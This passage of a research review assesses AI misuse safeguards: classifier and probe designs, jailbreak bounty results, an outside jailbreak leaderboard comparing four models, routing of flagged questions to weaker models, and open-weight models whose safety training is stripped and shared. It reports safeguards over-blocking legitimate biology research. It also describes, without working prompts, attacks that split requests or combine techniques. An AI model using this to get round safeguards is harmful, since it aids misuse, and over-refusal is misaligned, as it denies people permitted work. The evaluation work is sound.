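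By 2026, two kinds of attack were getting past the older design. One split a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent separately. The other produced answers that made no sense, or seemed harmless, to anyone who hadn't read the prompt. The older design missed these attacks because it classified prompts and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced its two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, but this took 50% more compute to run.

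They brought the cost down in two steps. First they put a small classifier in front of the large one, so that the large one had to check only about a tenth of the traffic. Then they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on the main model's activations, which costs almost nothing to run. The final system sends about 5.5% of exchanges on to the larger classifier and scores them by

0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

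Guan and colleagues' laboratory monitor also blocked answers when a probe's score was too high. The probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes, so pairing them worked better than pairing two text classifiers.

In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that elicited answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in real traffic |
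|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in cost. The older design added about a quarter to the cost of running the model in 2025, while the newest adds less than 1%.

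The drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

The evidence on robustness is also weaker than the ranking suggests. If the final system were no better than the one before it, we would expect 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and we would see one or none almost half the time. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate. This is stronger evidence that judging the prompt and answer together helps, but the comparison is rough because the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

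Although nobody in the reward program found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, expert attackers outside the program did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody found one for the final system in about 1,700 hours of attacks, but its predecessor's failure is a reason to treat that result as provisional.

Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Defenders can't rely on this loss, because newer research cited by Timm and colleagues found that it disappears as models become more capable.

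### One model sold with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, a system card from Anthropic (2026) described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "two configurations" of one new language model. Fable 5 was the version for general use. Less than three months earlier, the company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release and had let only a handful of organizations use the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

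Anthropic kept this arrangement in its November 9 upgrade. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos "are the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organizations that do security work or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

The safeguards sometimes pass a flagged question to a less capable model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. This is a third option besides stopping an answer and reshaping it. A user whose harmless question is flagged still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one, and a harmful request that gets past the weaker model's own defenses should produce less useful help.

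Fable 5.2 is an unusually clear case of latent capability. Its page lists Mythos 5.2's scores of 89.6% on rediscovering known software vulnerabilities and 85.1% on designing proteins that bind to a target. If the two products share their weights, as "the same underlying model" implies, then the model behind Fable has these abilities too, and the safeguards only control who can use them. By Deeb and Roger's definition, nothing has been removed. Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise, since the arrangement is meant to keep the abilities available to approved customers, whereas unlearning or data filtering would take them away from everyone.

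Safeguards seem to reduce ability only slightly outside the restricted subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

In the restricted fields, safeguards have severely limited legitimate use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to a weaker model. An overall refusal rate, such as the 0.05% for the 2026 classifiers, would not reveal this problem, because most users never ask about toxicology, even though it makes up most of what a toxicologist asks about. The same post announced an update that substantially reduces false positives but left this restriction in place.

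### What it costs to break four models

Nearly all of these figures come from the company that built the safeguards. To protect the system, Sharma and colleagues also left out some details of their method, which is sensible but makes the work harder to check. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* objects that developers in general measure safety privately, against their own standards, and have no duty to publish the results.

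FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran an outside test in June and July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker had put together. The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak for a model if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain.

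To save money, the researchers first tested each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They then tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and used all 72 only for those that passed again.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
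|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $14,000 as a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists. All the prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating actual costs.

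The judge agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 answers and rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. At that rate, a combination that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count. Grok and Gemini are therefore probably more vulnerable than their totals indicate.

Even where all 1,000 random combinations failed, up to about 0.3% of the 100 million possible combinations, or 300,000, could still work. The expert's 500 failures are more reassuring, since expert combinations worked far more often on the weaker models. But Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adjusts to the target's responses, because such searches are expensive to run. By Nasr and colleagues' standard, this is a test against fixed attacks, and Timm and colleagues present it as a minimum that a model should meet. The test also covers only the models of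 July, not later ones such as Fable 5.2.

Timm and colleagues used the same attacks on all four models, and the gap between the models is too large to be an accident of the test. The cause is less certain. They credit more than a year of work on layered defenses, beginning with Anthropic's classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI's in July 2025. That is plausible, but they could only send prompts to the finished products and read the responses. When Fable 5 didn't help, the reason might have been its safety training, a classifier that read the prompt, or a classifier that stopped the answer. Only the providers could compare these layers, by switching them off one at a time.

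Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the other four domains stayed about as weak or got worse. In Guan and colleagues' DPO models, by contrast, training on one kind of harm improved refusals of others. The change to Grok may therefore have been a filter for biology, though this is a guess.

### Models that anyone can download

People who download a model's weights can leave out the provider's classifiers and undo the safety training. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo announced that its researchers, working with FAR.AI, had tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one (*Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’*, 2026).

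This doesn't take an expert any more. Removing safeguards used to require time and deep knowledge, WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported in May, but had become much easier and more popular within months. Many users don't even have to do it themselves, because others publish the modified models:

- More than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in July 2026, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The site took down one marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained in November.
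- The maker of one removal tool says that people have used it to create more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).
- A startup in Palo Alto sells access to a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, without many of the usual safeguards. It launched this product in August 2026, the same month in which the original came out, Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

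These figures show how available such models are, but they are a poor measure of misuse. The first two counts probably overlap, the second comes from someone with a reason to report a large number, and one person or program can download the same model many times. Some users are also doing legitimate work, such as Timm and colleagues, who used a jailbroken open-weight model to write many of their test requests.

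Arditi and colleagues found that a model modified to stop refusing requests can keep nearly all of its general ability, so it remains useful. It would still lack any knowledge that developers had filtered out of its training data.

Official safety tests could easily miss the danger from open models whose safeguards have been removed. The Tech Policy Press commentary *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that an open model might be reasonably safe in the form the government tests, while people with bad intentions use a version without the safety features. A useful test would measure what the model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

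Open models also limit what the defenses of hosted models can achieve, because someone whose request Fable refuses can try a downloaded model instead. How much capability they give up depends on how far open models lag behind hosted ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, cites researchers who say that China's embrace of open weights is closing its gap with the United States.

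The two kinds of provider also differ in what they can learn from failure. Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default to monitor them for safety, so it can find some failures afterward and correct the classifiers. Its statistics don't include jailbreaks that no monitor notices, and the 0.05% rate counts only exchanges that the system flagged, rightly or wrongly. Developers of open-weight models don't have even this partial record. According to WYSU, they have no idea how people use their models, so a small number of known incidents would be very weak evidence of how often the safeguards fail.
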